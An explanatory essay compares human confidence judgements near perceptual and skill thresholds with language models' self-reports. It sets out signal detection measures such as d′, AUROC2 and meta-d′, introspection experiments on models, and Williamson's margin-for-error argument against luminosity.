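# Human self-monitoring near perceptual and competence thresholds as an analogy for AI self-reports

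## Confidence, thresholds and what an AI reports about itself

Self-monitoring, which psychologists call metacognition, is the ability to judge one's own perceptions, answers and skills. Experimenters mostly study it by asking people how confident they are in their answers and then checking whether the answers are right. People are worst at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when a stimulus is barely perceptible or a task is at the limit of their skill. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, now make similar statements about themselves, and researchers have begun to measure these statements with methods from perception research.

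In a typical trial, a person sees a noisy grating, a small patch of blurred stripes, on a screen for a tenth of a second. The grating is tilted to the left or right of vertical, and the person reports the direction and their confidence, from 0.5 (a pure guess) to 1 (certainty). Shekhar and Rahnev ran 20 people through 2,800 such trials each, at three levels of contrast. Dayan (2023) used their data in *Metacognitive Information Theory* to compare ways of scoring confidence.

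A language model's response can take the same form as the participant's. For example, when a user asks which treaty ended a certain war, the model may name one and report 80% confidence. Psychologists call the answer, which can be marked right or wrong, the type 1 judgement, and the statement about that answer the type 2 judgement.

We can judge whether a confidence rating of 80% is accurate only across many answers, because any single answer is either right or wrong. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) count a rating of 80% as well calibrated if 80% of the answers given that rating are correct. Calibration is only one of the things people mean by accurate self-knowledge.

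### Thresholds and the edge of competence

If an experimenter slowly raises the contrast of the grating, the share of right answers climbs from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, towards 100%. *Psychophysical measurements in children* calls the curve that relates stimulus level to the proportion of right answers the psychometric function. The threshold is the stimulus strength at which the success rate is midway between chance and perfection. In a two-choice task that means 75% correct, the convention used in *Perception of saccadic reaction time*, a study of eye movements. Because the curve rises gradually, people still do better than guessing somewhat below the threshold and still make mistakes somewhat above it.

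Experimenters often keep people near this point on purpose so that there are errors to study. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, a computer first adjusted the contrast for each participant, lowering it after two right answers in a row and raising it after one wrong answer. Such a procedure settles at the contrast where a step down is as likely as a step up. The probability of two right answers in a row is then one half, so the probability of a single right answer is about 71%.

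For AI agents, the closest equivalent to adjusting an image's contrast in a perception experiment is varying the length of a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses this approach. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, times human experts on software tasks, fits a curve of a model's success against that time, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts 50% or 80% success. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the 50% point was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

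The comparison with a grating is loose, though, because a grating at threshold is uncertain on every trial, while many tasks of "threshold length" are not. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length alone is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will reliably succeed or reliably fail.

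"Edge of competence" is therefore a better term for the range of tasks on which someone neither reliably succeeds nor performs at chance. This range can be wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at 80% success on tasks of about 70 minutes and 50% on tasks of about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 61 hours.

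### Two curves and a criterion

Some of the most widely used measures of how well confidence tracks accuracy rest on signal detection theory, an account of how an observer makes decisions from noisy evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of trying to tell whether somebody is walking towards you on a foggy street at night. According to the theory, footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number tends to be larger when somebody is there, but it varies from night to night even when nothing about the street has changed.

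If we collected the numbers from many nights when the street was empty, they would form a bell curve. The numbers from nights when somebody was approaching would form a second bell curve a little further to the right, equally wide in the standard version of the theory. The two curves overlap, so a middling number could have come from either, and no rule can sort every night correctly. The best an observer can do is choose a point on the scale, called a criterion, and answer "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. A "yes" is a hit if somebody is there and a false alarm if the street is empty. A "no" is a miss if somebody is there and a correct rejection if the street is empty.

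Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Nobody sees the curves themselves, but the observer's answers reveal how far apart they stand:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Landy's example has 60 trials with a signal and 60 without. The observer scores 47 hits, a rate of 0.783, and 21 false alarms, a rate of 0.35. The z-values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ = 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.169.

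The criterion is calculated from the same two rates. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, compute it as minus half the sum of the z-values, so it is zero where the curves cross. Landy's observer has a criterion of −0.20, a slight bias towards "yes". If the same observer had been more cautious and set the criterion one standard deviation above the noise peak, hits would have fallen to 57% and false alarms to 16%, with d′ still at 1.17. Someone looking only at the hit rate would have wrongly concluded that the observer's eyesight had got worse.

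For the tilted grating, one curve represents "left" and the other "right". If both tilts are equally common and the criterion is midway between the curves, 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35.

An observer can be more confident when the evidence is farther from the criterion, because it is less likely to have come from the other curve. For an observer who knows both curves, Dayan gives the probability of being right as 1/(1 + e^(−d′x)), where x is the distance of the evidence from the midpoint. At the 75% threshold, evidence one standard deviation from the midpoint justifies 79% confidence, and evidence a tenth of a standard deviation away justifies 53%. People need not work this way, and Landy points out that they can also judge their confidence from how long they took to answer or how well they have been doing so far.

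### Sensitivity, calibration and efficiency

The phrase "accurate self-knowledge" runs together three properties that have separate measures and that often come apart.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an observer's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. For example, one participant whose data Dayan used gave 998 answers at the easiest contrast, of which 855 were right. Dayan split the confidence ratings at 0.72. Of the 420 answers above the split, 415 were right, compared with 440 of the 578 below it. Confidence was therefore high for 49% of the right answers but only 3% of the wrong ones.

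A randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, counting each tie as half. This probability is the AUROC2, the area under the type 2 ROC curve. The curve plots the percentage of right answers above the split against the percentage of wrong answers above it, as the split moves along the confidence scale. A value of 0.5 means no insight into which answers were right, and 1 means that every right answer carried more confidence than any wrong one.

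Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who takes a general knowledge test and rates her confidence at 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one, while getting only 60% right. Her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving her an AUROC2 of 1. But her confidence averages 86%, so someone who took her ratings at face value would trust her far too much.

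In the reverse case, confidence is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish one case from another. Dayan recalls an old example of a weather forecaster who announces the average yearly chance of rain every morning, which is perfectly calibrated but no help in planning a picnic. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, applies the point to language models with two invented examples. Model A says 90% every time and is right 90% of the time. Model B says 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and is right 80% of the time.

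Tests of language models commonly report the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Model A has an error of zero on that measure and Model B has an error of 0.16, even though only Model B's stated confidence helps a user find the mistakes.

The third property, metacognitive efficiency, is needed because sensitivity depends on how good the observer is at the task. Fleming and Lau give the limiting case of someone who performs at chance. That person gets half the answers right by luck, and nothing could distinguish those answers from the wrong ones, so an AUROC2 of 0.5 is not a sign of poor introspection. More generally, one person may have a higher AUROC2 than another only because their eyesight is sharper.

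Maniscalco and Lau put the decision and the confidence judgement on the same scale. They calculate the d′ that an ideal observer, one that makes the best possible use of noisy evidence, would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. This value is called meta-d′. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, the share of the available evidence that confidence uses. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is lost by the time of the confidence judgement.

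Three invented observers on a two-choice task show that each property can occur without the others.

| Observer | d′ | Right answers | Average confidence | AUROC2 | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.35 | 75% | 75% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 3.0 | 93% | 60% | 0.73 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 60% | 95% | 0.58 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Ana says 75% on every trial, so she is calibrated, but her confidence doesn't distinguish her right answers from her errors. Ben's confidence distinguishes them better than the other two's, but he is very underconfident and uses only half of the information available to him. Cleo is very overconfident and can hardly tell her errors from her right answers, though no observer with her eyesight could do better. Whether Ben knows himself better than Cleo therefore depends on which measure is used.

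The M-ratio is less reliable near threshold, where its denominator, d′, is small. With a d′ of 0.2, an error of 0.1 in estimating meta-d′ changes the M-ratio by 0.5. Fleming and Lau therefore suggest taking the logarithm of the ratio or using the difference between meta-d′ and d′ instead. The ratio can also exceed 1, because people sometimes gain further information after they answer, as when they press the wrong key and immediately realize it. Later work, which both Dayan and the Servajeans cite, has found that the ratio still depends partly on task performance and on a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings.

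Meta-d′ is also hard to apply to language models, because it assumes a choice between two alternatives and most questions that people ask a chatbot are open-ended. Cacioli shows that forcing such data into the formula pushes the M-ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. He instead uses one of Dayan's measures, which gives the fraction by which the confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. For the participant with 998 answers, that uncertainty was 0.593 bits, and the ratings, split into two groups, reduced it by 0.094 bits, or 16%.

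Terminology varies across the literature. For instance, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls the AUROC2 a measure of "discrimination" and reserves "metacognitive sensitivity" for meta-d′ and the M-ratio.

### Reports on answers and reports on internal states

A self-report is a statement by a person or model about its own state, and AI systems give two kinds. The model that named a treaty and added "80%" gave one kind, a report on whether its answer was correct. *Don't Ask* (2026) observes that most research on what models know about themselves concerns this sort of factual self-knowledge. Such reports are straightforward to score in principle, because the answers can be checked against a source outside the model.

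A separate line of work studies models' reports about what is going on inside them while they run. Researchers have no known correct answers to check these reports against unless they create them. A fluent description of an inner state proves little, and even an accurate one may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design of language models. The description is correct, but the model can repeat it from training without inspecting its own workings. The paper counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, the internal state caused it, and the model could not have inferred it from reading its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state internally before or while putting it into words.

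Concept injection gives researchers a known internal cause against which to check a model's self-report. They add the pattern that represents a concept to the model's internal activity and ask the model what it notices. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers tell the model that half the trials will contain an injected "thought", then ask whether it detects one. As in a human detection task, a "yes" after an injection is a hit, and a "yes" on a sham trial, where nothing is injected, is a false alarm. The two rates give a d′, which measures how well the model detects changes to its own internal activity.

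A model's confidence ratings can contain information that its yes-or-no answers lack. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the internal activity of eight models and asked each whether anything had changed. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the yes-or-no answers had a d′ of zero, meaning they did not distinguish real changes from sham trials. Its confidence in those answers distinguished them weakly, with an area under the curve of 0.647, and averaged 0.62 after a real change and 0.86 on sham trials.

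### Why doubtful cases matter most

People who supervise AI systems can seldom check everything. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200. If the model's confidence ranks its answers perfectly, the reviewer can start with the least confident and catch all 200 errors. With an AUROC2 of 0.5, the reviewer catches about 40, the same as by choosing answers at random. Calibration instead helps the reviewer estimate, before checking any answers, that about 200 are wrong.

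Reviewers start with the outputs that carry the lowest confidence, according to *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms. If a tool doesn't state its confidence, they have nothing to sort by. An average score is no substitute, because it can hide poor performance on a particular task. One model in the study was 93% accurate across all the office tasks but only 32% accurate on reconciling accounts, where its verdicts on whether a statement balanced were about as accurate as chance.

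Automatic safeguards also rely on confidence. A system may pass a hard question to another model, decline to answer, or give more weight to the surer of several models. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) points out that all of these assume that stated confidence is informative about the particular question. Stated confidence can also be too coarse for these uses. Earlier studies cited in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found that models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale, and Cacioli mentions one in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. With so few values in use, a supervisor has few possible cut-offs between answers to trust and answers to check. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, therefore distinguishes how well a score ranks answers from the range of cut-offs it offers.

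Agents carry out long tasks on their own, so the model must in part judge for itself what is doubtful. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes the balance the company wants its models to strike between stopping at every possible question, which gives up most of the autonomy that makes an agent useful, and never stopping, which may lead the agent to misread what the user wanted. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, as tasks grow more complex, the company's coding agent already pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. If the agent is poor at recognising its own doubt, many moments when a person might have stepped in will pass unnoticed.

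A model's confidence reports are most useful near the threshold and at the edge of its competence, since nobody needs them on tasks it always gets right, and nobody should use its answers where it is known to be guessing. People's reports about themselves are least reliable in this same range. Which of the human patterns to expect in an AI's self-reports depends on why people do badly there. One possible reason is that weak evidence limits even an ideal observer. Another, argued by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is that knowledge needs a margin for error. Both reasons would seem to apply well beyond human beings. The cause may also be the particular way people judge themselves, and a model might arrive at its reports quite differently.

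## The view that weak evidence limits every observer alike

Someone who can barely see a grating has little information about which way it tilts, and therefore little about whether their answer was right. On the simplest account, this fully explains the threshold pattern. Nothing in the account is specific to brains, so it should hold for any reasoner whose confidence rests on the evidence behind its answer. Servajean and Servajean apply it to AI, arguing that d′ determines how much information is available for judging confidence and so sets an upper limit on metacognitive sensitivity in language models, as it does in people.

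### Deriving the ceiling

In Maniscalco and Lau's version of the two-curve model, the evidence x comes from a curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +d′/2 if the grating tilts right and at −d′/2 if it tilts left. The curves cross at zero, so when both tilts are equally common, an observer will be right most often by answering "right" when x is positive and "left" when it is negative.

The chance that this answer is correct depends on the heights of the two curves at x. The height of the right-tilt curve is proportional to e^(−(x − d′/2)²/2) and that of the left-tilt curve to e^(−(x + d′/2)²/2). If we divide the first by the second, the squared terms cancel and leave e^(d′x), which gives the odds that the grating tilted right. Converting odds to a probability, and writing |x| for the distance of x from zero in either direction, we arrive at the formula that Dayan gives:

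probability of being right = 1/(1 + e^(−d′|x|))

An ideal observer reports this probability as its confidence. Because d′ multiplies |x|, the same nonzero reading justifies less confidence when the curves are closer together. A reading two standard deviations from zero justifies 98% confidence if d′ is 2, 88% if d′ is 1, and 73% if d′ is 0.5. If d′ is 0, every reading justifies 50% confidence.

The same model gives the share of right answers, the average distance of the evidence from zero after right and wrong answers, and the ideal observer's AUROC2.

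| d′ | Right answers | Average distance, right answers | Average distance, wrong answers | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 1.35 (threshold) | 75% | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With a strong stimulus, the evidence seldom falls on the wrong side of zero, and when it does it is usually close to zero, so errors come with little confidence. With a weak stimulus, the evidence falls on the wrong side almost as often as on the right side, and almost as far from zero. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call the resulting graph an X-pattern: as the stimulus gets stronger, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones. At d′ = 0 the two lines meet, and the observer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

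Ranking answers by |x| ranks them by their probability of being right, so no other ranking based on x can separate right from wrong answers better. Servajean and Servajean gave three language models three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether the word "the" was missing from a sentence. As expected, the models' AUROC2 rose and fell with their d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9).

A version of the argument works without the bell curves. In a two-choice task, a reasoner that always gives the likelier answer has at least a 50% chance of being right on each question. If it is right only 55% of the time overall, most of those chances must be close to 50%, and no more than one in five can be 75% or better. The reasoner can best tell its right answers from its wrong ones when it is certain of some answers and purely guessing at the rest. Even then, its AUROC2 cannot exceed 1.5 − 1/(2a), where a is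 the share of right answers. This limit is 0.59 at 55% correct, 0.67 at 60% and 0.83 at 75%.

Both versions assume that the observer gives the likelier answer, but people don't always do so. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) work out the best possible confidence ratings for an observer with a d′ of 1 who is extremely reluctant to report a signal. With the criterion 2.5 standard deviations above the point where the signal and noise curves cross, this observer says "absent" almost every time and is right on about 51% of trials. Its AUROC2 can still reach about 0.76, compared with 0.66 for an unbiased observer with the same d′, because its confidence in "absent" helps separate signal trials from noise trials, while its answers barely do. The limit on insight therefore depends on both d′ and the criterion, and accuracy near chance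 is not enough to show that someone has no insight.

### Low sensitivity without bad monitoring

Cleo, the invented observer with a d′ of 0.5, had an AUROC2 of only 0.58 although she used all of her evidence. The ideal observer with the same d′ is also perfectly calibrated. Its confidence and accuracy both average 60%, and when it reports 73% confidence, it is right 73% of the time. The ideal observer stays calibrated and fully efficient at every positive d′ in the table.

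The derivation therefore doesn't predict overconfidence near threshold. The ideal observer reports more than 75% confidence on 73% of trials when d′ is 2, 33% when it is 1, and 3% when it is 0.5.

Overconfidence needs a further cause, such as a mistaken belief about how good one's evidence is. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 0.5 treats its evidence as if d′ were 2. It still ranks its answers in the same order, so its AUROC2 and M-ratio don't change, but its average confidence rises from 60% to 78%. Fleming and Daw's simulations similarly produce both over- and underconfidence by changing only what the observer believes about the noise in its evidence.

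The argument is also weaker outside two-choice tasks. The best available answer to an open-ended question may have a 2% chance of being right, and a reasoner may be well aware of that. A model that can answer half the questions on a quiz and invents answers to the rest scores 50%, but it could still tell the two halves apart perfectly. Middling success necessarily means poor insight only when each individual case is uncertain, as with a faint grating but not with many of the software tasks near GPT-5's limit.

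### Evidence that the answer did not use

So far the answer and the confidence rating have rested on the same reading, x. If the evidence fades or picks up noise before the observer rates their confidence, the observer falls below the ceiling. Barrett and colleagues modelled evidence that drifts back towards its no-stimulus average between the answer and the rating, and found that meta-d′ was below d′ in almost all cases. When they instead let evidence build up after the answer, meta-d′ was above d′.

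A second sample of evidence can help observers detect their own errors. In what Fleming and Daw call the postdecisional model, the observer answers from one sample and then rates their confidence from the sum of that sample and a new one. If d′ is 1 and the new sample is as good as the old, the combined evidence points against 46% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones. In those cases the observer can report less than 50% confidence, which means "I think I got that wrong". An observer who answers and rates confidence from a single sample can never report this, because a sample that favoured the other answer would have led them to give that answer.

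Evidence that arrives after the decision can raise the limit on how well confidence ratings separate correct from incorrect answers, but a limit remains. It depends on everything the observer knows when giving the rating. If the observer cannot see a grating at all, a second glimpse of it adds nothing, and AUROC2 stays at 0.5.

Fleming and Daw also consider a "second-order" model, in which the answer and the confidence rating draw on two separate but related samples. They compare this to judging someone else's answer. A bystander who watched the same display has their own view of it and can also use the other person's answer as a clue to what that person saw. In the model, people use their own answers in the same way, so confidence ratings should track accuracy better when people give them after answering than before.

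Fleming and Daw found this pattern in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. People's confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers better when they gave them after deciding than before. A model in which confidence depends only on the evidence for the answer would not predict this unless new evidence arrived in between.

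When the two samples are only loosely related, confidence can be informative even though the answers are not. In *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014), 450 people judged whether items followed a set of rules and rated their confidence. The researchers used part of each person's data to select those who performed at chance, then analysed the rest of their answers, so that a run of bad luck in the first part could not produce the result. These people were still no better than chance on the remaining answers, but their confidence distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones. The ideal observer at d′ = 0 could not have done this. The most likely explanation is that some knowledge of the rules affected their confidence but not their answers.

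Given such cases, the claim that the threshold pattern is a matter of arithmetic holds only for a reasoner that uses the same information to answer and to rate itself. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular person or model does this.

### Evidence against the chosen answer

A confidence rating can also leave out part of the evidence that produced the answer. Zylberberg and colleagues reported in 2012 that people weigh the evidence for both options when they choose, but base their confidence mainly on the evidence for the option they chose. Maniscalco, Peters and Lau turned this finding into a model in *Heuristic use of perceptual evidence leads to dissociation between performance and metacognitive sensitivity* (2016). In their model, an observer can get better at a task while getting worse at telling which of their answers are right.

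In the model, each trial gives the observer two numbers, one for the evidence that a grating is on the left and one for the evidence that it is on the right. The observer picks the side with the larger number. Under the balance-of-evidence rule, confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers, while under the response-congruent rule it depends only on the number for the chosen side.

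Suppose that left-hand gratings always have the same strength and produce evidence that averages 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", each with a standard deviation of 1. If right-hand gratings are equally strong, the observer is right 76% of the time. The evidence for "left" averages 1.29 when a "left" answer is correct and 0.92 when it is mistaken, so confidence under the response-congruent rule is a fair guide to accuracy.

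Doubling the strength of the right-hand gratings raises accuracy to 84%, because the observer misses fewer of them. But the observer now mistakes a right-hand grating for a left-hand one only when the left-hand evidence happens to be unusually high. Average left-hand evidence therefore climbs to 1.32 for mistaken "left" answers, while it stays at 1.29 for correct ones. As a result, confidence no longer helps much in telling correct "left" answers from mistaken ones.

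Maniscalco and colleagues tested this by showing people two patches of visual noise for 33 milliseconds, one of which contained a grating. The grating had a fixed contrast when it appeared on one side and one of five contrasts when it appeared on the other. Each of the five participants completed about 4,000 trials, but the analysis excluded one whose performance had gone from near chance to near perfect between sessions. As the variable contrast increased, meta-d′ rose for answers that named the variable side and fell for answers that named the fixed side. All four remaining participants showed this crossover, although it was statistically significant in only two of them individually.

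A second experiment suggests that people can drop the habit. Four participants wagered one to four points on each answer instead of rating their confidence, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Two of them no longer showed the crossover, while the other two still did. The average M-ratio was already about 1 in the first quarter of the first session, so there was no sign of slow learning. The payoffs were flawed, since the best strategy was to bet the maximum whenever one was doing better than guessing, but participants used the whole scale anyway. With four people in each experiment, the results show that the rule exists and that some people can abandon it, but not how common the rule is.

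The habit may be sensible. Maniscalco and colleagues point out that everyday perception rarely offers just two options. Once you have decided that an animal is a cat, keeping track of how much it resembles a dog, a rabbit and a table would take a great deal of effort, and strong evidence for "cat" is usually a good sign that you are right. *A decision-congruent heuristic gives superior metacognitive sensitivity under realistic variance assumptions* (2020) defends the shortcut as the better rule when the noise is modelled more realistically. The difference between the two numbers is the best guide only under particular assumptions about that noise. In *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, a simulated neural circuit reproduces the crossover, but a version that takes confidence from the difference does not.

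Other experiments, though not all, also point to unequal weighing. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, reviews studies that strengthened the evidence for both options while keeping accuracy the same. In one, people saw a left-tilted and a right-tilted grating on top of each other and judged which had the higher contrast. They were more confident when both gratings had high contrast, but no more accurate. Most studies of this kind found the same effect, but several found lower confidence with the stronger stimuli. Rahnev also notes that such dissociations are rare and often moderate in size, and that most changes to a stimulus move confidence and accuracy in the same direction.

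So the response-congruent rule can break the usual link between performance and self-knowledge, but because it only discards information, it cannot raise an observer above the ceiling. The crossover also depends on an unusual design, in which one stimulus varies in strength while the other stays fixed. When both are equally strong, as in most experiments, the rule makes confidence less efficient, but metacognitive sensitivity still falls towards chance as the evidence weakens.

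## The view that knowledge needs a margin for error

Weak evidence limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones over many trials. Timothy Williamson argues for a different limit, which does not depend on noise or on a long run of trials. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he calls a condition luminous if a person can know that it obtains whenever it does. He claims that even feeling cold and being in pain are not luminous, although it is hard to imagine being in pain and unable to tell. On his view, a person near the border of any state that can fade gradually may be in that state without being able to know it.

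### The slowly warming morning

Someone wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to whether she feels cold, so closely that if she is in a position to know it, she does know it. From one millisecond to the next she notices no change. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out Williamson's argument as four claims about this morning:

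1. Luminosity: whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

These claims cannot all be true. She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows that she does. By the margin for error, she therefore still feels cold a millisecond later. By luminosity she knows that too, and the same reasoning applies again. If dawn is at six o'clock, 21.6 million steps of this kind lead to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. The last two claims only describe the morning, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

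Egré (2006) shortens the argument to three lines in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*. Kp means the person knows p, and □p means p is true in all sufficiently similar cases.

Kp → □p (margin for error)

p → Kp (luminosity)

p → □p (what follows from the two)

The last line implies that a condition that holds in one case also holds in every neighbouring case, so it could never end through a series of small steps. This is true of "2 + 2 = 4", which always holds, but false of a feeling that fades.

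The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, explains why Williamson can deny that he has merely repeated that paradox. The margin premise applies only if one *knows* that one feels cold, and feeling cold is not enough, so without luminosity the reasoning stops after one step. The argument also doesn't depend on "cold" being vague. Srinivasan suggests stipulating a border at exactly 100 units of some sensation, and the reasoning still works.

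### A scale with a margin of five

In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), Williamson imagines a clock face without marks and a viewer who cannot tell neighbouring positions of the hand apart. For all the viewer knows, the hand may be anywhere within a fixed distance of its true position. The same model works on a straight scale. For example, coldness might run from 0 to 100 in whole numbers, with the person feeling cold from 50 upward and a margin of 5. She then knows something only if it holds at every reading within 5 of the true one.

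| True reading | Possible readings, for all she knows | Feels cold | Knows that she does | Knows that she knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 42 to 52 | no | no | no |
| 52 | 47 to 57 | yes | no | no |
| 57 | 52 to 62 | yes | yes | no |
| 62 | 57 to 67 | yes | yes | yes |

At 52 she feels cold, but she cannot rule out readings at which she would not. She can know that she feels cold only if the reading is 55 or above, where the lowest reading she cannot rule out is 50. To know that she does *not* feel cold, she needs a reading of 44 or below. From 45 to 54 she cannot know whether she feels cold, although at each of these readings she either does or does not.

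Knowing that she knows requires another 5. "I know that I feel cold" is true only at 55 or above, so it holds throughout her range of possible readings only if she is at 60 or above. Each further level requires another 5. At 100, the top of the scale, she has nine levels of knowledge about her knowledge, but not a tenth level.

A smaller margin narrows the range in which she feels cold without knowing it, but does not eliminate that range. With a margin of 1, she would know that she feels cold from a reading of 51. Only a margin of zero would make the condition luminous, and she would then have to distinguish every reading from the ones next to it.

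### Safety

According to Williamson, what happens a millisecond later matters to what she knows now because knowledge has to be safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that someone knows a truth only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Srinivasan gives an example in which you look out of a window and seem to see rain. It is raining, but you are looking at a picture of rain on a screen that a prankster has put up outside. If the rain had just stopped, you would still have believed it was raining, so your true belief is not knowledge.

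Berker's *Luminosity Regained* identifies a gap between this idea and the margin premise. Safety rules out false *belief* in similar cases. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, and her last true one may be safe. We could close the gap by adding that whoever believes she feels cold at one moment also believes it at the next, but then the woman would still believe it at noon, when she no longer feels cold.

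Srinivasan closes it with a weaker premise. It requires only that in some *possible* case, very like the actual one and with the same feeling, the woman believes that she feels cold when she no longer does, even if she never actually believes anything false. The premise follows from the empirical assumption that when creatures like us believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in very similar situations. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999. On the scale above, a person who believes at 50 that she feels cold is disposed to believe it at 49 too, where it is false.

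This makes the argument partly a matter of psychology. Srinivasan accepts that there could be creatures for whom feeling cold is luminous, but she thinks it a mistake to look for them instead of asking whether we are like that. Opponents can still reject her version of the argument by insisting that two moments a millisecond apart are not similar in the relevant sense. She finds that perverse, but she doesn't claim to have refuted it.

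### When the feeling is itself the belief

Weatherson and Berker both press the possibility that a feeling and the belief about it cannot come apart.

Weatherson starts from an ambiguity in "safe". A safe belief could be one whose *content* is true in all similar cases, or one that is itself true in those cases, whatever content it would have had there. Weatherson concludes that safety requires the second. For example, a man called Mr Davis correctly guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. The content of his belief is a truth of arithmetic and could not have been false, so his lucky guess would be safe in the first sense. It is not safe in the second, because he could easily have guessed 338 instead.

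Suppose that Mr Davis's brain works in such a way that his feeling cold *is* his belief that he feels cold. The belief then ends when the feeling does. Because it is never false in any similar case, it can count as knowledge right up to the point where he stops feeling cold. Weatherson calls such states self-presenting. He claims only that some may exist, and he doubts that there are many. Knowing where to buy the best Guinness is not self-presenting, and for states like that he accepts Williamson's argument in full.

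Berker's argument requires only a weaker link than identity. He supposes that if a person has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold, she believes that she feels cold only if she does. He argues that anyone who simply assumes there is no such link begs the question against luminosity.

Williamson anticipated this argument and answered it in terms of degrees of confidence rather than belief. When the woman is barely confident enough to believe that she feels cold, she is almost as confident a millisecond later. If she no longer feels cold by then, most of that confidence is misplaced, whether or not it still amounts to belief. On this view, she knows something only if there is no similar case in which she is nearly as confident of something untrue.

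Berker thinks the confidence requirement is too strict, and he invents a unit of felt cold, the freezon, to show why. A woman's feeling of cold falls from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in step from 1 to 0. She counts as feeling cold above 30 freezons and as believing it when her confidence is above 0.8. She crosses both thresholds at the same time, so she believes that she feels cold exactly when she does. Yet the requirement implies that at the last moment she feels cold, she doesn't know it, because an instant later her confidence is slightly below 0.8. Berker asks how her beliefs could be more reliable.

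Some defenders of luminosity call this "perfect calibration", but researchers who run experiments on confidence use the term differently. Srinivasan shows the difference with the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. When the glass is a fifth full, which is obviously less than half, Henry is still 20% confident that it is at least half full. By the experimenters' measure he is badly calibrated, because the glass is always at least half full when he is 80% confident and never when he is 20% confident.

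She then gives Berker's side a better example. Henrietta watches a glass drain, and her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point. It then climbs steeply and reaches 80%, her threshold for belief, exactly when the glass is half empty, so she never believes anything false. But when the glass is 49% empty, she is 79% confident of a falsehood, and if several of her decisions depended on it, she would act on it in some of them. Srinivasan makes the same point with a woman who is 70% confident that a row of real barns is a row of barns, and 69% confident that the row of fakes behind it is one too. If belief starts at 70%, she believes nothing false, yet it sounds odd to say that she knows the first row is a row of barns.

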